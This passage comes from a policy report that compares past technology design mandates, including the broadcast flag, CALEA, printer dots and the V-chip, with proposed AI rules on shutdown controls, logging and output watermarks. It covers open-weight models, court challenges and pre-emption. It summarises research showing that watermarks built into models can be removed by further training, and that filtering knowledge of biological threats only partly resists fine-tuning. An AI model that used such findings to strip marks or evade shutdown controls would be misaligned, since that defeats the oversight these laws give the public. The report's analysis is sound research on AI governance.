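Broadcasters have since adopted the approach the FCC rejected in 2003, and many stations now encrypt programmes they transmit in ATSC 3.0, a newer television standard marketed as NextGen TV. A private body, the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), runs the encryption system. ABC, CBS, Fox, NBCUniversal and Univision founded it, according to NewscastStudio's *NextGen TV transition exposes tensions between public airwaves and private control* (2025).

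Encryption solves the flag's main problem because noncompliant receivers can't show the programme. *The interactive PDNE*, a column in TV Technology, argued when the flag rules were new that reliable protection required both encryption and tight control over the devices that could decrypt. Broadcasters now have both without a government mandate.

In TV Technology's *A3SA* (2026), the authority's managing director, Joe St. Jean, argued that without protection the most valuable programmes would move to subscription services, as studios and broadcasters had argued in 2003. He also said that nearly 40 television models, which account for the "vast majority" of the 18.5 million compatible sets sold, can decrypt programmes with or without an internet connection.

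The HDHomeRun, a tuner that sends broadcasts to screens around the home, has NextGen TV certification but can't show encrypted channels. Its manufacturer, SiliconDust, says A3SA has not provided an approved way for such a device to decrypt programmes offline. The National Association of Broadcasters blames SiliconDust's design choices. Both positions appear in Lon.TV's *Broadcasters To Encrypt Emergency Messages with DRM*, written by a campaigner against the encryption. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told the FCC that A3SA's licensing lets private companies decide who may make a television receiver, according to TV Technology's *Securing the Future of Broadcast TV in the U.S.*

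The dispute now includes emergency alerts, which travel inside the encrypted signal. SiliconDust asked stations to switch off encryption for a national test on 17 November 2026, so that any ATSC 3.0 receiver could show the message. Three services did so, but most encrypted services did not, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Silicondust* (2026).

The FCC has not decided what to do. In October 2025, after thousands of complaints from viewers, it asked whether an encrypted signal still counts as "broadcasting", which the law defines as transmissions intended for the public to receive. It also asked what authority it has to set standards for the encryption, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Tees Up Next Gen TV Transition for October Open Meeting*. Tayloe and Daneman (2026) reported in *Carr* that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said on 2 December 2026 that the agency was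 not "all in" on ATSC 3.0 and would consider the future of broadcasters' frequencies the following year.

The nearest equivalent of encryption in AI is hosting, which keeps the weights on the provider's computers. Published weights are more like an unencrypted broadcast, because a required feature works only if the user's software implements it. A law that made it too risky to publish weights would push developers towards hosting. Customers would then need one company's permission to use a model, much as HDHomeRun owners depend on A3SA.

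### The gap that CALEA left on purpose

Congress wrote two large exceptions into CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law. It exempted "information services", a category that includes electronic messaging. It also excused carriers from decrypting anything a customer had encrypted, unless the carrier had supplied the encryption and held the information needed to decrypt it. The FCC later narrowed the first exception by extending the act to broadband and some internet telephone services, but messaging apps remained exempt.

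Much communication has since moved to those apps. In 2016 WhatsApp finished giving its roughly one billion users end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. A broadband provider can comply fully with CALEA by giving the police a suspect's internet traffic, but the police still can't read the WhatsApp messages in it. They have to get the messages another way, such as from a seized phone or an unencrypted backup.

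Most people probably chose these apps because they were cheap and convenient, not because they wanted to avoid wiretaps. Counterfeiting moved to inkjet printers in a similar way. Displacement can therefore be very large even if few users know about the mandate.

The gap has also had benefits. After the Salt Typhoon intrusions into American phone networks, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised senior officials and other likely targets to use end-to-end encrypted messaging. That advice was useful because Congress had not required the apps to build in access for the police.

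The encryption exception favours companies that give up control, because a carrier that doesn't hold its customers' keys can't be required to decrypt their messages. An AI law that applied only to companies with control over their models would create a similar incentive to publish the weights. The incentive would probably be weak for the largest developers, which make their money selling access and would lose far more by giving a model away than by building a stop control. It could matter more to a company that already gives its models away and is deciding whether to also offer a hosted version.

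### What survives in downloaded weights

Because users can remove any marking software that comes with a downloaded model, the alternative is to train the model's weights so that its output already carries the mark. Meta did this with Stable Signature, which built a watermark into the decoder, the part of an image generator that produces the final picture. In 2024 researchers removed the watermark by training the decoder further, and the pictures were still of similar quality.

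Later research on text has been no more encouraging. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) found that existing watermarks for open language models were not durable under common modifications, including further training, merging two models, and compressing the weights to save memory. People routinely modify models in these ways for other reasons, so a watermark could disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

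Safeguards against dangerous knowledge can last longer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, equivalent to about 2,500 books of 90,000 words each. Models withstood less than a tenth as much when developers added safeguards only after the original training.

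This is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but probably not for a well-funded laboratory. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

Filtering can't protect a watermark. It works by leaving knowledge out, so anyone who wants that knowledge back has to teach the model a whole subject. A watermark is a behavior the developer has added, and a user can train it away without teaching the model anything new. Logs and stop controls are even weaker, because they are part of the software around the weights, and the user chooses that software.

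### Do the AI laws cover open models?

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, appears not to cover developers that only publish model weights. It applies to a company only if the company passes a $500 million revenue threshold, operates the AI system or a product that contains it, and offers it to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".

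A download might count as a "similar mechanism", but the bill's two examples both involve customers using a model on the provider's computers, so a court could reasonably decide that handing over a copy is different. A company that gives its weights away would also find it hard to earn $500 million from them, unless regulators counted related income such as consulting or advertising. The bill separately exempts anyone who operates or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

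The Department of Homeland Security could try to close this gap. When it updates the bill's definitions each year, it must consider how developers make their weights available. But a broader definition would not let a developer stop copies on other people's computers.

The wording causes a more immediate problem for a company that both sells access to a model and publishes its weights. The hosted service could bring the company within the bill, which would then require it to be able to "shut down such technology". If that phrase includes downloaded copies, the company could comply for future models only by not publishing their weights, and it could not shut down the copies people have already downloaded. If the phrase covers only the company's own copies, the company can comply easily, but downloaded copies will keep running. The GNU Radio dispute was about a similar ambiguity in the word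 "component". Congress could prevent another such dispute by stating that the duty covers only copies that the company runs or controls.

Europe's rules cover more open models. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from most of its duties, but not from the marking rules in Article 50 or the rules for high-risk systems. A free image generator with a ready-made interface therefore has to mark its pictures. Someone who publishes only the weights may be able to argue that the marking rules don't apply, because according to the act's preamble, a model becomes a "system" only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

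Whether the model is open source matters less for logging. A company that builds recruitment software from an open model becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must add the logs itself, whatever the original developer did.

California regulates open models through licences and download sites, with duties on providers, licensees and the sites themselves. From January 2027, AB 853, as passed in 2025, bars large download sites from knowingly offering a generator that doesn't add the required hidden marks. The word "knowingly" matters because the largest site, Hugging Face, offers more than two million models and couldn't test them all.

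In both jurisdictions, the durability standard for marks is easier on open-source developers than the FCC's robustness rule would have been. It concerns whether the mark survives in a picture or recording, and doesn't expressly require the generator to resist modification by its user. A developer can therefore argue that an open generator complies if it adds a durable mark by default, even though a user could remove that function.

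### How much escapes?

In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the strongest hosted ones. That delay has some value for a shutdown requirement. If a dangerous ability first appears in a hosted model, the provider can shut the model down, and governments have a few months to prepare before an open model has the same ability. The delay would help much less if the provider failed to notice the danger.

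A marking requirement gains almost nothing from the delay. Someone who wants to fake a photograph of a politician can often use an older open generator, and people who have already downloaded one can keep using it regardless of the law.

Hardware limits the problem for the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory, or 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Few people own such equipment, so most will use the model through a company that runs it and can log or stop their use. Many image generators are small enough to run on a good gaming computer. Open models are therefore a greater problem for marking than for shutdown or logging, at least while the most capable models remain this large.

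### Ways to deal with the gap

The most practical option is to place duties on the companies that host open models for customers. The American bill already covers a host that earns enough from a single system. A lower revenue threshold would cover more hosts, but it would also burden small companies, and some users would move to hosts abroad. Regulators could go further and make download sites check what they offer, as California does to a limited degree. That would probably keep the most popular unmarked generators off the main sites, though people could still share them elsewhere.

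Social media platforms can help only with content that still carries a mark or looks artificial. Their duties in California and China are useful against careless users, but platforms will find no mark on content from an open model that someone has altered to stop marking its output.

Regulators could also require controls in the chips that run AI models. The FCC took a similar approach when it required written promises from buyers of demodulators, a part that every receiver needed. But a demodulator had one job, whereas the same chip can run a marked generator, an unmarked one or a weather forecast. Most American proposals have had a narrower purpose. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require a way to check the location of advanced chips sold abroad. That year Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, argued against building kill switches or backdoors into chips and cited the Clipper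 Chip as a warning.

Governments could also restrict the release of weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) argues that some future models may be too dangerous to publish. This is the only option that prevents the gap from opening, but it also has the biggest drawbacks. Outside researchers could no longer examine models closely, and hospitals or law firms could no longer run the best ones on their own computers to keep data private. An American restriction would not bind Chinese developers, so it could leave American users with a choice between hosted American models and open Chinese ones. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring the risks rather than imposing immediate restrictions.

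Governments can also accept the gap, as Congress did with encryption in 1994 and as EFF urged the FCC to do for software receivers. This is the sensible choice for marks, because under a marking rule mainstream products still label most of what ordinary users produce with them. A robustness rule strict enough to stop everyone else would in practice ban open-source generators.

Accepting the gap is much harder to justify for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single altered copy might cause a catastrophe. Nobody can recall published weights, so any check for such abilities has to happen before release.

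## Which design mandates have courts upheld or struck down?

US courts have generally upheld design mandates when Congress clearly gave an agency the power to impose them, and struck them down when the agency had to infer that power. Free speech and privacy played a small part in the older cases but matter more for AI, because some of the new requirements make companies publish information or record what their customers write.

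The D.C. Circuit hears many of the challenges to FCC rules. Five of its rulings show the pattern:

| Required feature | Year | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four extra wiretap functions under CALEA | 2000 | Sent back to the FCC | The FCC had not explained why the act required them |
| Spoken descriptions of television pictures for blind viewers | 2002 | Struck down | No statute gave the FCC this power |
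| Digital tuners in new televisions | 2003 | Upheld | A 1962 statute let the FCC require sets that receive every channel |
| Broadcast flag | 2005 | Struck down | No statute gave the FCC power over a receiver after the broadcast |
| Wiretap access for broadband and internet telephony | 2006 | Upheld, 2 to 1 | The court deferred to the FCC's reading of CALEA |

### The broadcast flag and implied power

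The FCC had no statute about copying to cite when it ordered manufacturers to make receivers obey the broadcast flag, so it relied on "ancillary jurisdiction", an implied power to make rules that help it carry out its other duties. The D.C. Circuit explained that the FCC can use this power only if the subject falls within its general authority over communication by wire and radio, and the rule is reasonably ancillary to a responsibility that Congress has given it.

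The flag failed the first condition. The FCC can regulate a television while it receives a broadcast, but the flag played no part in the transmission and had no effect until reception was over. Judge Harry Edwards, writing for a unanimous panel, concluded that the rules were "ancillary to nothing". He also cited two statutes, from 1962 and 1982, that gave the FCC specific powers over receivers. Congress would hardly have needed to pass them if the FCC already had a general power.

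The FCC acknowledged that it might be using its implied power over manufacturers in this way for the first time. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy voted for the order despite doubts about its jurisdiction, and hoped a court would review the rules before they took effect.

The case nearly failed because challengers must show that a rule would probably harm them, and these challengers were library and consumer groups, not manufacturers. They met this requirement with a sworn statement from a librarian at North Carolina State University, who helped a professor put short clips from the Univision network online for a Spanish course. AI developers would have less trouble showing harm, because they would have to comply with a safety mandate themselves.

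The judges did not decide whether the flag conflicted with copyright law or whether the FCC had justified it properly, so Congress could have revived it by passing a statute. Congress passed one for the spoken descriptions in 2010, eight years after the court struck them down, but never passed one for the flag.

### CALEA and the end of deference

CALEA applies to "telecommunications carriers" and exempts "information services". It also lets the FCC treat a company as a carrier if its service replaces a substantial part of local telephone service and doing so is in the public interest. The FCC had already classed broadband as an information service under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defines the term almost identically. For CALEA, however, the FCC called broadband a hybrid, covering the part that transmits data and exempting functions such as email storage.

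The D.C. Circuit accepted this reading in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Judge David Sentelle, joined by Judge Janice Rogers Brown, applied the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they preferred another. Sentelle had joined Edwards's opinion on the broadcast flag a year earlier. The two votes are consistent because CALEA expressly allowed the FCC to extend the law to new services, while no statute gave it comparable authority for the flag.

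Edwards dissented, calling the FCC's explanation of the hybrid category "utter gobbledygook". The act defines an information service as something a company delivers over telecommunications. He reasoned that if the FCC can always separate out and regulate the telecommunications part, the exemption for information services covers nothing. He accepted that the police might need access to broadband but thought the FCC had to ask Congress for the power, and he cited his own broadcast flag ruling. He partly agreed with the majority, because he thought the FCC could have covered internet telephony, which plainly replaces the telephone.

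The broadband result depended on the court's deference to the agency's interpretation of the statute. The majority quoted an earlier opinion that had called a government interpretation "a bit of a stretch" but still upheld it under *Chevron*.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can give weight to an agency's view. Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* remain binding, so broadband providers still have to comply with CALEA.

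The FCC would find the same case harder to win today. In January 2025 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, struck down the agency's net neutrality rules. It decided, without deferring to the FCC, that broadband is an information service under the 1996 act, which is how Edwards had read the similar words in CALEA. But under *Loper Bright* Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and CALEA's clause on replacement services looks like an example. The FCC would probably still win on internet telephony but might well lose on broadband.

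This makes vague drafting of AI laws riskier. A court would probably leave the Department of Homeland Security discretion over the rule and definitions that the AI Kill Switch Act assigns to it. But if the department decided that the bill's phrase "similar mechanism" covered published weights, it would have to persuade a judge that this was the best reading. Under *Chevron*, a reasonable reading would have been enough. Courts also wouldn't have to accept an agency's narrow reading of a statute, such as the FCC's 2025 reading of CALEA's security duty.

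### The tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests for laws that make a company disclose something:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
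- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test applies to some compelled commercial disclosures. The information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, the duty must be reasonably related to a substantial interest, and it must not be unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

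The choice of test often decides the case, and courts disagree about when *Zauderer* applies. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was controversial. Courts have since extended that reasoning beyond politics and rejected cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk. However, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's notice about the radiation limits for carrying a phone in a pocket.

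The Ninth Circuit is harder on laws that make companies give opinions. In 2024 it applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, according to Midpage's summary of *X Corp. v. Bonta*. In November 2026 it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The blocked reports involve much more estimation and judgement. This fits Sokhansanj and Arnold's observation that judges are more comfortable with facts about how a product works than with statements that carry the government's view of it.

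Software is a harder case because code can both express ideas and make a machine do something. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for breaking DVD copy protection. The judges accepted that code is speech, but they applied an intermediate test similar to *Central Hudson* because they found that the order targeted what the program did.

Recent rulings on social media apply similar reasoning to product design. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit left parts of a California law on addictive feeds for children in force (Parker, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*). But it blocked one design rule, a default setting that hid the number of likes on a post, because the rule singled out particular information. In August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected attempts by Meta and TikTok to stop the state from enforcing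 the law against them (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

### A label, a watermark and a shutdown control

Courts have upheld country-of-origin labels on meat under *Zauderer*. A visible label saying that AI made a picture is similar because it states a fact without saying that the picture is bad. Requiring the label is harder to defend in court when the fact is debatable. If someone used AI only to brighten a photograph, the words "AI-generated" could mislead viewers, and a court might not consider them purely factual.

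Mandatory labels on political speech have fared poorly in court. California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive AI content about elections and required satirists to label their work in text as large as the largest text in the video. Christopher Kohls challenged the law after making a parody campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, finding that the label would have filled Kohls's entire screen, and struck it down in August 2025. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, filed a brief in March supporting the challengers.

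A hidden watermark should be easier to defend because it conveys plain facts about a product and, since nobody can see it, doesn't drown out anyone's message. A developer could still argue that California is forcing it to put a message in every picture. But a judge might decide that a signal readable only by software is not speech, in which case the state would need only a rational reason for requiring it. A text watermark would be harder to defend because it affects the choice of words, but California's act doesn't cover text.

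A mark that identified the user would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A law requiring printer dots would have been open to the same objection, that it prevented anonymous speech. California's mark identifies only the tool, but an anonymous author would have a stronger case if the provider had to hand over records linking marks to customers to the police.

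A duty to build a shutdown control mainly regulates what a machine can do. The best free speech objection to it is one Apple raised in 2016, after a court ordered the company to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that making its engineers write code was compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no court ruled on the argument. The argument is probably too broad to succeed, because it would also threaten any safety rule that requires software, including rules for car brakes.

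Using the control would raise a more serious problem, because stopping a popular model would interrupt the lawful writing and research of millions of people. A court's decision would depend largely on the reason for the order. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution took place, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. An order to stop a model that was breaking into computers would be similar. If officials ordered a shutdown because they disliked a model's answers about an election, a court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny, and the order would probably fail.

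### When built-in monitoring becomes a search

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so it doesn't cover a company that decides on its own to scan its customers' messages. It can apply if the government requires or encourages the scanning. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches. It did so even for tests that federal rules permitted but did not require, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted to share the results. The court still upheld the tests as a reasonable way to prevent accidents.

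Congress avoided much of this problem in the law on child sexual abuse images. Online services must report such images if they find them, but the statute says they don't have to look. Courts have relied on that provision when treating a service's own scanning as a private search. The AI Kill Switch Act would similarly require incident reports but not monitoring. If Congress added a monitoring duty and a company found evidence of a crime that way, the defendant could argue that the company had searched without a warrant as the government's agent.

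Logging raises separate questions about keeping records and handing them over. The Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that making banks keep copies of customers' transactions was not in itself a search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand. The city could make hotels keep the registers, but it had to give the hotels a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court required a warrant for a week of location records that a phone company held about its customer.

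US courts would therefore probably uphold a logging duty like the EU's, as far as it only requires providers to keep records. They would be unlikely to uphold the EU's rule that authorities can demand those logs without going to court, unless the provider could object first. Police would probably need a warrant to get a person's conversations, since conversations can reveal at least as much as a location history.

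Governments could also require data centres to monitor computing power, for example to detect the secret training of a very large model. The closest ruling is a 2018 Seventh Circuit decision on a city's smart meters, which recorded each home's power use every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting these readings was a search because they could show what people were doing indoors. It upheld the programme because the city was collecting the data to run its electricity supply, not to prosecute anyone. A data centre's total use reveals much less about any individual. Monitoring would be harder to justify if it showed what each customer was computing, or if the data routinely went to the police.

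### The challenges to state AI laws

Several of the main lawsuits come from Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. They are still at an early stage:

| State law | What it does | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Requires summaries of training data | In force. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled ten days later |
| California AB 2839 and AB 2655 | Restrict election deepfakes, with duties on speakers and platforms | Struck down in August 2025. California's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in March 2026 |
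| Minnesota HF 1606 | Bans AI tools that undress people in pictures | A judge refused to suspend it on 4 September 2026. A news site reported in October that xAI had blocked it |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Required care to prevent discrimination by AI | Repealed by July 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued |

xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is the most important case for AI marks because it could change the legal test for every factual disclosure. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted work. xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague.

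On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case continued. He treated the summaries the law requires as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. But he thought the law differed too much from the misleading advertising at issue in *Zauderer* to apply that case's lenient test, so he used the stricter *Central Hudson* test. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but xAI needed to show that it was likely to win. The trade secrets claim failed at this stage because xAI had described the industry in general terms without identifying secrets of its own.

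At the appeal hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The Knight Institute's brief argued for a relaxed test when a law provides accurate information about a commercial product (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

xAI wants the court to confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising, or at most to speech that proposes a sale. That would also call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to publish safety frameworks, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Visible AI labels would lose their easiest defence too. But marks could survive even if AB 2013 did not. xAI says that even a partial list of its data sources could help its rivals, whereas a watermark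 that names the generator gives away very little.

Minnesota's law is closer to a design mandate. The developer of a general image generator can comply only by making it block the forbidden pictures, and each violation can cost $500,000. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it unconstitutionally restricts speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to suspend the law mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it before suing. The judge did not discuss whether the free speech claim was likely to succeed, and xAI appealed the ruling the same day.

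A month later, gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk's xAI Blocks Minnesota's Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported that xAI had stopped enforcement. If so, the order probably came from the appeals court. It would not necessarily mean that the judges thought the ban unconstitutional, because appeals courts sometimes suspend a law just long enough to consider the case. The report may also be unreliable, because it places the challenge's success before the law took effect, which the court's timetable contradicts.

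### Federal attempts to override state laws

An existing federal law can override a state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Judge Mendez struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, on this ground. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, already protected the platforms from liability for what their users posted.

No comparable federal statute covers AI models. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were "more than minimally burdensome", according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). The president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law breaks an existing federal rule.

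xAI sued Colorado over its AI bias law in April 2026 on several constitutional grounds, which PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) lists. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law made companies discriminate by race and sex but exempted AI tools that promote diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). That argument would not work against a requirement for watermarks or shutdown controls. The department also supported xAI in its dispute over Minnesota's nudify ban (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

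xAI's Colorado complaint also relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from favouring their own businesses over those elsewhere. Developers may use it against California's marks, since a company that marks pictures for Californians may find it simplest to mark them for everyone. But the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023. It upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms that had to change were in other states.

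Trump's order also told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The broadcast flag ruling would be a serious obstacle, because no statute gives the FCC general power over AI models. The D.C. Circuit held in a 2019 net neutrality case that the FCC can't override state law in an area it has no authority to regulate.

Congress could solve this problem for the administration. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House and congressional negotiators were discussing limits on state AI laws in return for support for online child safety legislation, but had not agreed on a text. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that a bipartisan House draft that month would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development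 of AI models". Courts would have to decide what that phrase covers. It probably covers a duty to publish safety plans before training a model, but might not cover a duty to mark the images a model generates.

### What to expect from each kind of law

A requirement that hosted models have a stop control would have the best chance in court if Congress clearly imposed it by statute. Companies could not then argue that the regulator lacked authority, which is the argument that defeated the FCC's broadcast flag rule, and their free speech objection to building the control would be weak. They would have a stronger case against particular shutdown orders or any duty to monitor their users.

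Courts are most likely to strike down an agency rule that rests on an old or vague statute. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended the deference that had saved CALEA's extension to broadband. Companies may also have spent money preparing for a rule before a court decides whether it is valid. If the FCC adopted a disclosure standard for AI without new legislation, that would be a good test of this prediction.

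States have a general power to regulate products, so their laws don't depend on an agency's implied authority. The greater risks to these laws come from the First Amendment and Congress. California's requirement for hidden marks should hold up well against a free speech challenge because the marks state neutral facts about a company's own product. Laws that require labels on political satire, or reports in which a company must take a position on a disputed danger, are more vulnerable. Congress could override any of these laws by statute, even after courts had upheld them.

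European courts would review the same requirements differently, partly because the AI Act is itself legislation, so its main duties don't depend on an agency's reading of an older law. The EU's Court of Justice can examine whether the EU's treaties allowed the act. In a rights challenge, it would mainly consider whether a duty interferes with privacy, expression or business more than its purpose justifies. The court upheld large compulsory health warnings on cigarette packets in 2016 but struck down the Data Retention Directive for covering almost everyone. A compulsory AI label is therefore probably more likely to survive a challenge in Europe than in the United States, and a duty to store everyone's conversations is probably less likely to.

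## How far do these precedents carry over to AI?

The three precedents are a better guide to hosted models run by a few large companies than to models that anyone can copy. They probably also make design mandates look more troublesome than most adopted mandates are. Six other cases support the lesson that people move to products without an unwanted feature, but they also show that a feature can reach every product and still do very little.

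### How the choice of cases biases the forecast

CALEA, the printer dots and the broadcast flag are well known partly because they went wrong or made people angry. Congress ordered regular audits of CALEA, campaigners decoded the dots, and library groups took the flag to court. Mandates that work without complaint leave a much smaller written record.

If researchers write more often about mandates that ran into trouble, forecasts based on their work can be badly distorted. Suppose governments had imposed 100 design mandates and 20 ran into serious trouble. If researchers wrote about 15 of those 20 but only 10 of the other 80, then 60 percent of the mandates in the literature would be troubled, three times the true rate.

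An obscure mandate is not necessarily a success, though. Some fail because nobody uses the feature, and outsiders find out only if someone pays for a survey.

The cases are also mostly American. CALEA and the flag were American rules, and much of the evidence on the dots comes from American government papers. The flag failed because Congress had not given an agency power over receivers, and the question of an agency's powers doesn't arise in the same form in the EU or China. Displacement depends less on the country, since counterfeiters almost anywhere could buy an inkjet printer.

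All three features served the police, central banks or copyright owners and gave the buyer nothing. AI requirements are partly meant to improve safety, but that may not reduce users' resistance. American drivers rebelled against seat belts, even though the belts were meant to save their lives.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because all three precedents got at least as far as a final rule or a working agreement, whereas many proposals fail earlier, as the Clipper Chip did. Forecasts based on these precedents are therefore probably too pessimistic about mandates already in force and too optimistic about bills.

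### Six other mandates

Six more cases provide a partial check. They aren't a random sample either, and five are American, but they include safety features and some requirements that met little opposition.

In 1962 Congress allowed the FCC to require that new televisions receive ultra-high frequency (UHF) channels, which most sets in use could not. Most manufacturers opposed the bill but cooperated once it passed, according to the trade magazine Sponsor (1964). The share of television homes with a UHF set rose from 7.3 percent in 1963 to 54.9 percent in 1969, and the number of commercial UHF stations rose from 88 in 1964 to 182 in 1970. But *The Impact of UHF Promotion*, by the economist Webbink, points out that the older channels were running out anyway, so the law may not have caused much of that growth. The share of UHF stations making a profit fell from 57.3 percent in 1962 to 44.9 percent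 in 1968, partly because new stations tend to lose money at first.

The seat-belt interlock was much less popular. From August 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new cars not to start until the people in front had pulled out or fastened their belts. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study in which 59 percent of drivers wore belts in the 1974 models, compared with 28 percent in the 1973 models, which had only a light and a buzzer. Many motorists then disconnected or bypassed the interlock, and the gains shrank. In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks. The agency switched to a reminder lasting four to eight seconds, which had no significant effect in a later test.

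The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required digital audio recorders to let their owners copy an original recording but not copy that copy. Manufacturers negotiated an exemption for computers, which few people could then use to copy music. Within a few years, compressed music files made computers the obvious tool for copying music. According to the trade magazine TWICE, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the act did not cover the Diamond Rio, a portable music player, because a computer made its recordings. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit refused to extend the act to computers built into cars. Project DisCo's *The D.C. Circuit Rejects Sweeping Interpretation of Audio Home Recording Act* explains the ruling from the winning side, since the industry group behind the site had filed a brief in the case.

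The V-chip lets parents block television programmes by their rating, and all but the smallest new sets sold in the United States have had to include it since January 2000. In 2001, 40 percent of parents owned a set with the chip. Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001) found that 53 percent of these owners didn't know they had it and 17 percent had used it. Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011) reports that the share of all parents who had used it rose from 7 percent in 2001 to 15 percent in 2007. Most who tried the chip found it very useful.

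FCC rules first adopted in 1996 require mobile carriers to help emergency services locate callers. FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2015) set tougher targets, based largely on a plan that the four national carriers had negotiated with public safety groups. Carriers had to locate 40 percent of emergency calls to within 50 metres, or to a specific address, within two years, and 80 percent within six. FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025) reported significant improvements, but said that emergency centres often couldn't use callers' height data. Carriers measured height from a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, and few centres could convert that into a floor number. The carriers had also abandoned a planned national database of indoor locations.

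Banknote detection, the central banks' system for blocking copies of money, is voluntary like the dots. Several leading manufacturers had adopted it for personal computers by March 2004, according to the Bank for International Settlements. The central banks' anti-counterfeiting group (CBCDG) asked Adobe not to publicise the feature in Photoshop, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the system doesn't track users and that a number of countries are considering legislation, purchasing preferences or import restrictions, which gives manufacturers a reason to volunteer. The central banks still maintain the system, and Currency News reports that their current agreement for the technology runs until the end of 2029.

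### Which conditions mattered

The three main precedents suggest five conditions for success: the mandate covers few firms, users don't resist the feature, they can't easily switch to a product without it, the legal authority is clear, and someone keeps the feature secure. In this table, "yes" means the case met the condition.

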